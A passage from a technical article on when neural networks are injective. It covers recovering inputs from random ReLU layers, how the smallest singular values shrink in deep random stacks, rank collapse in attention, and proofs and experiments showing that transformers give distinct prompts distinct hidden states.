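| 2 | 8.267 | 1.2338 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 1.1479 |
| 4 | 10.124 | 1.0668 |

Each layer needs a smaller expansion ratio than the one before, so most of the widening happens in the first layer. For networks of any depth, Maillard and colleagues cite a result of Paleka and Clum that a width of order n·L log L at layer L is enough for injectivity.

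### Recovering the input layer by layer

Each positive coordinate of a ReLU layer's output y gives a linear equation, w_i·x = y_i, and each zero gives an inequality, w_i·x ≤ 0. A linear program can therefore find an input that produces y. If n or more coordinates are positive and the weights are Gaussian, the equations alone almost surely determine x.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, applied this repeatedly, from the last layer to the first. They proved that if every layer has independent Gaussian weights and an expansion ratio of at least 2.1, then for any fixed input, the method recovers it exactly except with probability exponentially small in n. The proof works at any depth because the input to each layer is independent of that layer's weights. The method only requires solving one linear system per layer.

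For arbitrary weights, the problem is much harder. Lei and colleagues showed that deciding whether any real input to a four-layer ReLU network produces a given output is NP-complete. The solver has to guess which hidden units were active, and the number of possible patterns can grow exponentially. With random expanding layers, no guessing is needed, because solving for one layer's input reveals which units of the previous layer were active.

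The ratio 2.1 gives no guarantee for inputs chosen after the weights. Puthawala and colleagues showed this by feeding handwritten digits to a single random layer with that ratio. As they moved the input gradually from a digit towards minus the average of the rows, the number of active rows fell below n, and infinitely many nearby images then had the same output.

Noise makes wider layers necessary. For Gaussian layers at least 5 times as wide as their input, Lei and colleagues showed that if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered input is at most the largest error in the output times a constant raised to the power of the depth. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) describes a related algorithm that also uses the inequalities from the zero outputs and the fact that hidden values can't be negative.

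The lower Lipschitz constant of an injective layer determines how much inverting the layer can amplify errors. Let s be the smallest σ_min, over all x, of the matrix formed by the active rows. For a layer of width m, Puthawala and colleagues proved a lower bound of s/√(2m). *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) improved this to a fixed multiple of s that doesn't depend on m. The Lipschitz constant is at most s and can be smaller. For example, with one input and outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), s is 1, but the inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart and their outputs are only √2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√2.

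### Biases and bounded inputs

With a bias b, a row is active at x when w·x + b ≥ 0. Haider and colleagues proved that if the active rows span ℝⁿ at every point of an open or convex set of inputs, the layer is injective on that set. The converse holds for open or strictly convex sets, including ℝⁿ and any ball.

A ReLU layer is injective on ℝⁿ if its rows with non-negative biases would form an injective layer on their own. This condition isn't necessary, although Puthawala and colleagues state that only those rows matter. For example, the outputs ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1/2) together determine every real x, but only the first has a non-negative bias, and it can't distinguish inputs below −1.

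Biases can't reduce the width needed on all of ℝⁿ. Far from the origin, w·x outweighs b, so if a random layer without biases has collisions, it still has them after we add biases. Independent Gaussian biases don't raise the threshold either. They act like the weights of one extra input that always equals 1, and one extra input makes no difference to the ratio when n is large.

Large biases can make the layer injective on a ball of radius r. If each bias is at least r times the length of its row, every row is active on the whole ball, so the layer is affine there and any full-rank weight matrix makes it injective, even a square one. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) gives a method for finding smaller biases that still suffice. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, which have an expansion ratio of 1.5, a bias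 of 1/2 on every row makes the layer injective on the unit disc.

Standard initial biases are much too small to keep every row of a square layer active. An input with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1 has length 64, and in PyTorch's default scheme each row has length about 0.58. Keeping every row active on the ball of radius 64 would therefore require biases of about 37, but the default biases are at most 1/64.

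Without biases, restricting the inputs to a ball doesn't affect whether the layer is injective, because we can shrink any two inputs with the same output until both fit inside. Fixing the length of the inputs rarely makes a non-injective layer injective. If x has at most n − 2 active rows, some direction r is perpendicular to x and to all of those rows. For small ε, the inputs x + εr and x − εr have equal length and the same output, and we can rescale both to the required length.

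### A hidden layer four times as wide as its input

The original transformer contained ReLU layers with 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, and an expansion ratio of 4 is still common. With Gaussian weights and no biases, a fixed input to such a layer has about 1,024 active rows. It has fewer than the necessary 512 with probability about 5 × 10^(-119). Even for a billion inputs chosen before the weights, it is almost certain that every output determines its input.

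Recovery is also numerically stable near a typical input, because the active rows behave like a Gaussian matrix with an expansion ratio of 2. With He initialisation, the σ_min of this matrix is about 0.59.

The layer is probably not injective on all of ℝ⁵¹², because its ratio is well below the predicted threshold of 6.698 and also below the non-rigorous lower bound of 5.32. The negative of the average row no longer gives a collision, since about 1.23n rows are active there. But the argument from Cover's theorem still gives a collision with probability at least 24 per cent. With probability 1/2, some input makes the first 1,024 rows all inactive, and fewer than 512 of the other rows are then active with probability 0.49. However, Gordon's theorem implies that at this ratio, for large n, every nonzero input has at least about 0.25n active rows.

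If two inputs collide, every later layer also gives them the same output. This affects very few inputs when the layer is four times as wide as its input, because the directions in which collisions occur make up, on average, about 5 × 10^(-119) of the sphere.

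## Many random layers in a row: how the smallest singular value shrinks

A stack of L linear layers without biases multiplies its input by the product A_L⋯A₁ of its weight matrices. Suppose these are independent n × n Gaussian matrices with entries of variance 1/n. Each one is almost surely invertible, so the product is too, and the stack is injective on ℝⁿ at any depth. But the smallest singular value of the product falls exponentially with depth. At width 100, general inputs can't be recovered in 32-bit arithmetic after just five or six layers.

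### Lyapunov exponents

Let s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_n be the singular values of the product. The Lyapunov exponent λ_k is the limit of (log s_k)/L as L grows, so s_k behaves roughly like exp(λ_k L). The name comes from the study of dynamical systems, where, as Ipsen (2014), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of rectangular real, complex and quaternionic Ginibre matrices*, explains, the exponents measure how fast nearby trajectories separate. Exact values are known for only a few kinds of random matrix. Charles Newman found them for real Gaussian matrices in 1986. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, write his formula as

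λ_k = ½ [log(2/n) + ψ((n − k + 1)/2)],

where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large x, ψ(x) is close to log x. The smallest exponent involves ψ(1/2) = −1.964, so at n = 100 it is ½(−3.912 − 1.964) = −2.94. In the long run, each extra layer therefore multiplies σ_min by about 0.053.

| Singular value at n = 100 | Exponent | Factor per layer | Factor over six layers |
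|---|---|---|---|
| largest | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 51st | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 91st | −1.20 | 0.30 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99th | −2.24 | 0.11 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| smallest | −2.94 | 0.053 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

*Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices* (Akemann, Burda and Kieburg, 2014) derives the exponents for complex Gaussian matrices from the exact joint density of the singular values. The smallest exponent at n = 100 is −2.59, so σ_min falls a little more slowly than for real matrices. A complex Gaussian number is close to zero only if its real and imaginary parts are both small, which makes nearly singular matrices rarer.

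### Why the smallest exponent has this value

One over σ_min is the largest factor by which the inverse A₁⁻¹⋯A_L⁻¹ stretches a vector. Start with a fixed unit vector w. As in the argument for a fixed matrix plus noise, the inverse of one Gaussian matrix of variance 1/n stretches w by √n/|g|, where g is a standard Gaussian. For A_L⁻¹, call this Gaussian g_L. The next inverse acts on a vector whose direction is independent of it, so it contributes a factor of the same kind, and in total

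|A₁⁻¹⋯A_L⁻¹w| = (√n/|g₁|) ⋯ (√n/|g_L|).

The average of log|g| is −0.635, so the logarithm of each factor averages ½ log n + 0.635. At n = 100 this is 2.94, the negative of Newman's value.

The most-stretched direction can do better than a fixed w, but not by much. A random unit vector has a component of order 1/√n along that direction, so the largest stretch exceeds the stretch of a random vector by a factor of order √n at most. Averaging the logarithms gives, for every n and L,

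L|λ_n| ≤ average of log(1/σ_min) ≤ (L + 1)|λ_n|.

So the exponent, although a limit for infinite depth, predicts the average at finite depth to within the shrinkage from one layer. Hanin and Paouris's general bounds cover all the exponents at once, but for the smallest one they are informative only when the depth well exceeds the width.

Ipsen's formula for the fluctuations gives log σ_min a standard deviation of about 1.1√L across random draws. After six layers this is 2.7, so σ_min often differs from its typical value by a factor of 15.

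### Six layers at width 100

The gap between the largest and smallest exponents is 2.93, so the condition number grows by a factor of about 18.8 per layer, and each layer loses 1.3 decimal digits of accuracy. Single (32-bit) precision guarantees no accuracy once the condition number exceeds 1.7 × 10⁷, the reciprocal of its relative rounding error. At the long-run rate, the condition number is 2.3 × 10⁶ after five layers and 4.4 × 10⁷ after six. But σ_min can be smaller than its value at that rate by up to one more layer's factor, so many stacks pass the limit at the fifth layer.

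Multiplying the σ_min of the separate layers gives a far more pessimistic bound, because the layers' least-stretched directions rarely line up. A single layer of width 100 has a σ_min of about 0.0043 (the geometric mean), so the product for six layers is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁸ from the exponent. For general n, each added layer multiplies the bound by 0.43/n and the true σ_min of the stack by 0.53/√n. The true σ_min therefore shrinks faster with depth in wider stacks, and at width 4,096 each layer multiplies it by 0.0083.

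A leaky ReLU network behaves like such a product near any given input. Each activation multiplies about half the coordinates by the slope α and leaves the others unchanged. Undoing it divides those coordinates by α, which for α = 0.01 makes a typical vector about 71 times longer. The network's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. At width 100 and variance 1/n, each layer multiplies the Jacobian's smallest singular value by roughly 0.053/71, or 0.00075. The network's lower Lipschitz constant can't exceed this singular value at any input, so the margin of injectivity shrinks at least as fast.

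### The other singular values

Hanin and Paouris also showed that if we square all the singular values and take the L-th root, the results spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 as n and L grow, however large one is relative to the other. After 20 layers, about half the singular values are therefore below 0.001, and after 100 layers about 87 per cent are.

Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, proved the same law for any entries with mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. Theorems about one matrix rarely need a density, but events that are rare for one matrix can become likely in a very long product. For example, a matrix of random signs has rank one with probability 2^(2n−1−n²). If the number of layers is exponential in n², one such matrix probably appears, and the product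 then has rank at most one. When n is fixed, the individual exponents depend on the entry distribution, and only their overall spread becomes universal as n grows.

The largest singular values separate much more slowly. The two largest exponents differ by about 1/(2n), so at width 100 the second singular value takes about 200 layers to fall by a factor of e relative to the first. A stack can therefore lose its least-stretched directions within a few layers and still be far from rank one.

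### Shrinking angles in ReLU networks

The gap between the top two exponents, λ₁ − λ₂, determines how fast two inputs become parallel. In a linear stack, the area of the parallelogram they span grows like exp((λ₁ + λ₂)L), while the length of each side grows like exp(λ₁L). The sine of the angle between them is the area divided by the product of the side lengths, so it shrinks like exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)L), which is about exp(−L/(2n)).

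In ReLU networks, angles shrink even when the width is infinite, because ReLU makes all coordinates non-negative. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied this for independent Gaussian weights, scaled to keep the typical size of the hidden values steady. If θ is a small angle before a layer of width n, the typical angle θ′ after it satisfies

log sin²θ′ ≈ log sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n.

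The middle term weakens as the angle gets smaller. By itself, it would make the angle decay like 3π/ℓ after ℓ layers, as predicted for infinite width. The last term comes from random fluctuations and shrinks the angle by a further factor of e^(−1/n) per layer. It eventually dominates, so the decay is exponential at any finite width. The linear calculation explains this factor. For two nearby inputs, about half the units are active, so the layer acts like a linear layer of width n/2, for which the gap is 1/n.

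Jakub and Nica checked the theory on 5,000 random networks of width 256, with inputs 0.1 radians apart. Their more precise formula for the fluctuation term gives a typical angle of about 0.067 after 30 layers, compared with 0.076 at infinite width, and the simulations followed the finite-width curve. After 1,000 layers, the predicted angle is about 0.0003 at width 256 and 0.009 at infinite width. They also trained 45 architectures on three image data sets and found that those with a smaller predicted final angle tended to have lower test accuracy. They trained each network for only one pass over the data, so this is evidence about early learning.

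It is still practically impossible for the two inputs to collide. Every unit of some layer would have to be inactive for both, which at width 256 has probability at most 2^(−256), or about 10⁻⁷⁷, per layer, and therefore at most about 10⁻⁷⁴ over 1,000 layers.

The vectors don't have to become short either. Arpit and Bengio (2019) proved in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* that He initialisation approximately preserves the lengths of all inputs at once if the layers are wide enough for the depth and the input dimension. For a linear map, this would bound σ_min, because the difference of two inputs is also an input. With ReLU, the difference of two outputs is not the output of the difference, so a network can preserve every length while the angles between its outputs shrink.

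### Rank collapse and batch normalisation

If all pairwise angles shrink, the hidden vectors of a whole batch of inputs end up close to a single line. The matrix with these vectors as its columns is then close to rank one, which researchers call rank collapse. Daneshmand and colleagues measured this in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* by counting the matrix's singular values above a small threshold. They trained networks of increasing depth on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. In plain networks, the count in the last hidden layer collapsed with depth, and networks with more than 10 layers learned almost nothing in the time allowed. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its typical size over the batch, kept a high count and trained almost as well at 32 layers.

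For linear networks, Daneshmand and colleagues proved that batch normalisation keeps the average number of singular values above the threshold from collapsing at any depth, and that this number grows with the width. The proof assumes full-rank inputs, standard random weights and a small random branch added to a skip connection. In simulations, the same behaviour appeared without the skip connection. Without normalisation, a linear network with Gaussian weights converges to rank one even if every layer has a skip connection.

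Two interventions suggest that the rank itself affects training. When the researchers adjusted the weights of very deep plain networks before training to raise the rank, these networks learned faster than batch-normalised ones. When they chose initial weights that weaken the effect of batch normalisation on the rank, standard image networks could no longer fit the CIFAR-10 images.

The theorem doesn't bound σ_min. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so it can keep many singular values large while the smallest is close to zero. Making them all equal would require multiplying by the inverse square root of a full matrix.

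### Rank collapse in attention

Transformers contain attention layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens in the sequence, where a token is a word or part of a word. Averaging makes the vectors more alike. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, recount that in networks made only of attention layers, the token vectors converge to a common vector doubly exponentially with depth.

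Suppose the token vectors have length 1 and every two of them have dot product ρ. A weighted average then has squared length ρ + (1 − ρ)Y, where Y is the sum of the squared weights. If two tokens use different random weights, their averages still have a dot product of about ρ. One attention layer therefore changes the cosine of the angle between two tokens from ρ to about

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Y).

If attention is spread over many tokens, Y is tiny and the new cosine is close to 1. With 1,024 tokens and standard weights, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 1 and Y is about 0.0027, so one layer raises a cosine of 0.1 to about 0.98.

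Larger query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, make attention more selective. Giorlandino and Goldt found a sharp threshold for very long sequences. For nearly perpendicular tokens, the threshold is reached when the standard deviation of the scores equals the square root of twice the natural log of the sequence length, or about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Above it, each token attends to a few random others, and training becomes unstable. The remedy is to keep the weights below the threshold and add each token's original vector back strongly enough for the network's depth. In tests on a 60-layer model trained on short stories, the initialisations that broke either condition failed to train.

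The direction of attention also matters. With all scores equal, two-way attention gives every token the average of the whole sequence, and the attention matrix has rank exactly one. With a causal mask, as in most language models, each token averages only itself and the tokens before it. If y_i is the average of the first i vectors, then

x_i = i·y_i − (i − 1)·y_{i−1},

so no vector is lost. In fact every causal attention matrix is invertible, because it is triangular with positive entries on the diagonal.

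Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, studied an idealised model of trained attention that replaces the score matrix with the diagonal matrix of its singular values. For causal attention, they proved that the i-th singular value is at least 1/(3i), so for 512 tokens σ_min is at least 1/1,536. But most singular values are small. With equal scores, their squares add up to 6.8 at this length, so at most 27 of the 512 can exceed 1/2. For two-way attention with a few dominant scores, all but a few singular values tend to zero as the sequence grows.

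Rank collapse in attention means that the token representations within one prompt become similar to each other, which doesn't imply that two different prompts have the same hidden states.

### Orthogonal weights, weaker branches and normalisation

The simplest way to stop σ_min from shrinking in a linear stack is to use random orthogonal weight matrices. As Arpit and Bengio recount, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that all singular values then equal 1 at every depth. But if a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01 is added, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian still falls by a factor of about 71 per layer. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) explains that an activation must have a slope close to 1 in absolute value almost everywhere to preserve the rank, but that this leaves the network nearly linear.

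Residual connections keep the layers close to the identity. Each layer has the matrix I + W, where the entries of W are Gaussian with variance τ²/n and τ is below 1. For a fixed vector x and large n, Wx is nearly perpendicular to x, so the layer multiplies the squared length by about 1 + τ². The inverse is I − W + W² − …. When it acts on a fixed vector, the terms are nearly perpendicular and their squared lengths are multiplied by 1, τ², τ⁴, …, so the total squared length is multiplied by 1/(1 − τ²). Over many layers, the product's σ_min is multiplied by √(1 − τ²) per layer on average. With PyTorch's default variance this factor is 0.82, although a single such layer has a σ_min of 0.29.

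Even this decay is exponential, but it stops if the branch also shrinks with depth, for example when τ = 1/√L. With this scaling, all singular values of a wide, deep stack lie between about 0.22 and 4.6, according to a calculation with free probability, a theory of products of large random matrices.

| Linear stack | Condition number |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/n, width 100 | grows 18.8-fold per layer |
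| Identity plus Gaussian, variance 1/(3n) | grows about 1.4-fold per layer |
| Identity plus Gaussian, variance 1/(Ln) | about 21 for the whole stack |
| Orthogonal | 1 |

According to Everett, many leading language models don't scale down their branches, and rely instead on where they place normalisation. In the Pre-Norm design, each branch normalises its input, but the main stream of hidden vectors is not normalised. The stream grows as branches add to it, so the ℓ-th branch has a relative size of about 1/√ℓ. In the linear model above, branches of this size make the spread of the singular values grow as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. In the Post-Norm design, the network rescales the stream after every addition, so the branches keep the same relative size and the spread remains exponential.

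Everett measured the effective rank of the Jacobian, which equals the width if all singular values are equal and falls towards 1 as a few become much larger than the rest. In Pre-Norm networks of width 256, the effective rank stayed above 20 per cent of the width at every depth and weight scale tested, and all the networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. In deep Post-Norm networks with large weights, it fell to 1 or 2 per cent of the width, and accuracy dropped towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

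Effective rank doesn't determine whether a network is injective. A Post-Norm network ends by rescaling its output to a fixed length, so its outputs lie on a sphere with one dimension fewer than the input space. The network therefore can't be injective on ℝⁿ, and its Jacobian always has a singular value of exactly zero. Yet Everett found that the directions removed by rescaling account for at most 0.4 per cent of the full rank, or about one direction in 256. The plain Gaussian stack, by contrast, is injective at every depth even though its effective rank collapses.

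### Recovering an input from a deep stack

A stack of 100 Gaussian layers of width 100 is almost surely invertible, but its condition number is around 10¹²⁸. To recover an arbitrary input by inverting the matrices, one would need to know the weights and the output to well over 128 decimal digits, while double precision has about 16.

Choosing between two known inputs is much easier. If we fix them before drawing the weights, each layer multiplies the distance between them by a random factor close to 1. After 100 layers, the median distance is about 0.61 times the original, and in 95 per cent of draws the distance is between 0.15 and 2.4 times the original.

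ReLU layers make even this task harder as the depth grows. In the network of width 256, two inputs that start 0.1 radians apart typically end up about 0.0003 radians apart after 1,000 layers. The relative rounding error of single precision is thousands of times smaller than this angle, so the final hidden vectors still differ when stored in that format. In bfloat16, rounding typically moves each vector further than the distance between them.

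## A transformer at initialisation: why different prompts get different hidden states

Language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are transformers. They read a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table gives each token a vector, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has two branches, attention and an MLP (a small network with one hidden layer), and adds the output of each branch to that branch's input:

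x → x + Attention(LN(x)), then x → x + MLP(LN(x)).

LN stands for LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. The MLP acts on each position separately, so only attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. A position's hidden state in a layer is the vector at that position after that layer's block. Only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

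The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and hidden states of 768 numbers. Its vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens, and a prompt can be up to 1,024 tokens long. With random real-number weights, different prompts almost surely get different hidden states, even though several parts of the network discard information.

### Why full rank is not enough

The weight matrices of a random transformer almost surely have full rank, but this doesn't make its parts injective:

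- An attention head in the smallest GPT-2 maps 768 numbers to 64. A 704-dimensional space of changes to its input therefore has no effect on the values it passes on.
- LayerNorm gives the same output if we add a constant to every coordinate of x. It also gives the same output for x and 2x, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.
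- GELU, the activation in GPT-2's MLPs, takes the same value at −0.5 and at about −1.05.

Even with skip connections, the network can't be injective on arbitrary input vectors. Suppose we could replace the embeddings of a two-token prompt with any two vectors of 768 numbers. The last hidden state would then be a continuous function from 1,536 dimensions to 768, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem every such function maps some pair of different inputs to the same output.

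But a prompt can't produce arbitrary vectors, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length (about 10^4,814 for 1,024 tokens). *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that transformer components are not injective on continuous inputs but that the whole model is injective on practically any finite data set. For a finite or countable set of prompts, it is enough to prove that each fixed pair collides with probability zero. Two groups proved this in 2025, in quite different ways.

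### Following a difference from block to block

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) needed to assume injectivity for a theorem about causal abstraction, a way of interpreting networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they proved that if two prompts have different tokens at some position, their hidden states at that position almost surely differ in every layer at initialisation.

The embedding vectors of two different tokens almost surely differ, because for them to agree, the first coordinate of one would have to equal a particular number. Now suppose that two different vectors x and y reach the same position of a block's MLP step. Let a(x) be the vector of hidden activations in the MLP, and let W be the weight matrix that follows. The bias is the same for both inputs and cancels, so a collision requires

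x + W·a(x) = y + W·a(y).

- If a(x) = a(y), the two branch outputs are equal. The equation then reduces to x = y, which is false. The skip connection has kept the inputs apart.
- If a(x) and a(y) differ in some coordinate i, consider the first coordinate of the equation. Once we fix all weights except W₁ᵢ, only one value of W₁ᵢ satisfies it. A weight from a continuous distribution takes that value with probability zero.

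The same argument works for the attention step, with the joined outputs of the heads as a(x) and the attention output matrix as W.

How the branch computes a(x) doesn't matter, so low-rank heads, LayerNorm, GELU and ReLU are all allowed. Even rank collapse can't cause an exact collision. If ReLU turns off every hidden unit for both inputs, then a(x) and a(y) are both zero, and the skip connection passes x and y on unchanged. Without the skip connection, the two inputs would collide in this way with positive probability.

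To cover all prompts at once, we fix the weights of the earlier steps. The hidden states that can reach the next step then form a countable set, and the next step's weights are independent of that set. Any two distinct states in the set collide at the next step with probability zero. Since there are only countably many pairs, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

The theorem applies only to positions where the prompts have different tokens. Take the prompts "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", with one token per word. The hidden states at the second position almost surely differ, so the full matrix of hidden states identifies the prompt. At the third position both prompts start with the same vector, and the proof doesn't show that attention makes the hidden states there differ.

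### A single function of all the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's hidden state differs too. For two fixed prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states, where θ is the list of all the model's parameters. The network combines sums, products, exponentials, inverse square roots of positive numbers, and an activation such as tanh or GELU. These are all real-analytic, so D is too. By Mityagin's theorem, D is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. So if a single setting of the parameters gives the two prompts different last-token states, random parameters with a joint density almost surely do as well.

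The setting doesn't have to resemble a useful model, and there are two cases.

- **The prompts have different last tokens or different lengths.** Set all weights in the branches to zero, so that every block passes its input on unchanged. The last state is then the sum of a token vector and a position vector. We can choose these vectors so that the sums differ.
- **The prompts have the same length and the same last token.** Find the first position where they differ, and choose the parameters so that one head in the first block makes the last position attend almost entirely to it. Give one of the two differing tokens an embedding e and the other the zero vector, and let the head pass on only the component along e. The head's output is then large for one prompt and close to zero for the other. With all other branch weights zero, this difference reaches the last layer.

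In the second case, one of the differing tokens may also be the shared last token. The construction gives the last token the embedding e, so the other differing token must get the zero vector.

The number of pairs is finite, so almost surely no two prompts have the same hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends this argument to output distributions. Next-token probabilities are also analytic in the parameters, so different prompts almost surely produce different predictions, though the difference may be tiny.

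### What the two theorems cover

| | Sutter and colleagues | Nikolaou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states that differ | those at positions where the tokens differ | those of the last token |
| Activation | any, including ReLU | real-analytic, such as tanh or GELU |
| Random parameters | independent, from continuous distributions | with a joint density |
| Prompts | any countable set | a finite vocabulary and a maximum length |
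| Stage | initialisation only | initialisation and after gradient descent |

Combining the two proofs gives a result found in neither. At initialisation, a ReLU transformer with independent continuous weights also almost surely gives any two different prompts different last-token states. The first attention step comes before any ReLU, so the analytic argument applies to it even in a ReLU transformer. Both example settings separate the prompts by the end of this step, so the last-token states almost surely differ after it. The block-by-block argument then carries this difference through all the later steps.

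The position vectors matter for prompts of different lengths. Many newer models, including Llama, instead use rotary embeddings, which affect only how strongly positions attend to one another. If a prompt repeats a single token, all its positions then start with the same vector. A weighted average of equal vectors doesn't depend on the weights, so all positions have equal hidden states in every layer. The last-token state is therefore the same however many times the token is repeated, for every choice of parameters. Llama avoids this collision by putting a special start token before the prompt.

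von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, states the theorem in a form that allows for such cases. For each layer, either the map from prompts to last-token states has a collision for every choice of parameters, or it is injective for almost every choice. A rotary model without a start token falls under the first alternative if its prompts can have different lengths.

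### After gradient descent

Training could in principle undo the injectivity that random initialisation provides. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss is θ²/2. A gradient step of size 1 replaces θ by θ − θ = 0, so every starting point ends up at the same value. If two prompts have the same hidden state at θ = 0, they will have the same hidden state after one step with probability one, whatever distribution the initial θ was drawn from.

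Nikolaou and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a transformer doesn't flatten the parameter space in this way. A step of size η replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The determinant of this map's Jacobian is a real-analytic function of θ, so it is enough to find one point where it isn't zero. At θ = 0 the second derivatives of the loss are easy to compute, and for one training example the determinant equals

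(1 − η²|w|²)^d,

where d is the width of the hidden states and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1.

The Jacobian is therefore invertible except on a set of volume zero. Near all other points, the step doesn't map any region of positive volume to a set of volume zero. If the parameters have a joint density before the step, they also have one after it, so the theorem for random parameters applies again. This argument works for any fixed number of steps and any sequence of training batches, but it doesn't cover the limit of infinitely many steps.

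The theorem assumes that the parameters have a joint density, but in most implementations they don't, because the LayerNorm scale factors start at exactly 1 and many biases start at exactly 0. This is harmless at initialisation, because both example settings work with these values and we can treat only the remaining parameters as random. After a gradient step, the proof no longer applies as it stands, because the starting points form a set of volume zero. Adding a little random noise before training to the parameters that start at constant values would restore the guarantee.

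von Strauss extended the argument to other training methods, including idealised versions of Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which the proof treats as additional parameters. They start at exactly zero in practice, so the same gap appears. The extension also excludes methods that clip weights or gradients, or that update the weights in low precision.

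### How large the difference is at initialisation

Neither theorem gives a margin. We can estimate one for the smallest GPT-2 by changing the first token of a 1,024-token prompt and following the effect on the last token's state through the first attention step. In a common implementation, the weights and embeddings start as Gaussians with standard deviation 0.02, except in the output matrix of each branch, where the standard deviation is divided by √24.

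1. After LayerNorm, the vector at the first position changes by a distance of about √768, or 28.
2. The value matrices of the heads multiply this distance by about 0.55, and the output matrix by about 0.11.
3. Attention is nearly uniform at initialisation, so the last position gives the first one a weight of about 1/1,024.

The last state therefore moves by about 0.0017, which is 0.2 per cent of its length. Changing the last token moves it by roughly its whole length. The effect of changing one early token is inversely proportional to the prompt's length, so the hardest prompts to tell apart are long ones that differ in a single early token.

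A change of 0.2 per cent is smaller than bfloat16's largest rounding error, which is 0.4 per cent for each number. But if we compute the state exactly and then round it, about half of its 768 stored coordinates still change, so these two prompts still have different states.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models, counting two last-token states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile (a large mixed collection of text) and Python code, and compared the states of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. The search covered GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories, a small model trained on children's stories. They found no collisions in any layer. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

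| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold. The distances increase with depth at least partly because the hidden states get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances in other models by the average length of the states in each layer, the ratios stayed roughly constant across layers.

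A search of this kind gives little evidence about all possible prompts. A function that assigned each prompt a random 40-bit string would have vast numbers of collisions among the 10^4,814 longest prompts. But 5 billion pairs would produce 0.005 collisions on average, so the function would almost certainly pass the same test. Randomly chosen texts also tend to differ in nearly every token, which makes them easy to tell apart.

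To find harder cases, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, extended each one by every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. But these pairs differ only in the last token, which has a direct path to the last state through the skip connections. Pairs that differ only in an early token would be a more demanding test.

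von Strauss tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. The prompts were prefixes of up to 512 tokens from 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The models ran in bfloat16, and a collision meant that two stored vectors were identical in every bit. None occurred in any layer.

He also estimated a lower Lipschitz constant, defined as the distance between two last-token states divided by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. It got smaller as the prompts got longer, but this may largely reflect the definition. The estimate used random pairs of texts, which differ at almost every position, so for 512-token prompts the divisor is close to 512. The smallest distances, relative to the norm of the states, hardly changed with prompt length.

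In one experiment, he trained a small GPT-2 from random weights and measured how far each prompt's last state was from its nearest neighbour. The 1st percentile of this distance stayed between about 0.16 and 0.24 times the average length of a state throughout training, with no trend. Training thus seems to have preserved a margin between the states of ordinary texts that was already there at initialisation.

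### Rounding weights and rounding hidden states

Rounding a model's weights gives another network, which still computes its hidden states with many digits. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini to 8 and to 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance in the last layer grew in every case, by factors between 1.5 and 5. (This comparison gives a full-precision minimum of 1.27 for Llama, not the 0.62 in the table above.)

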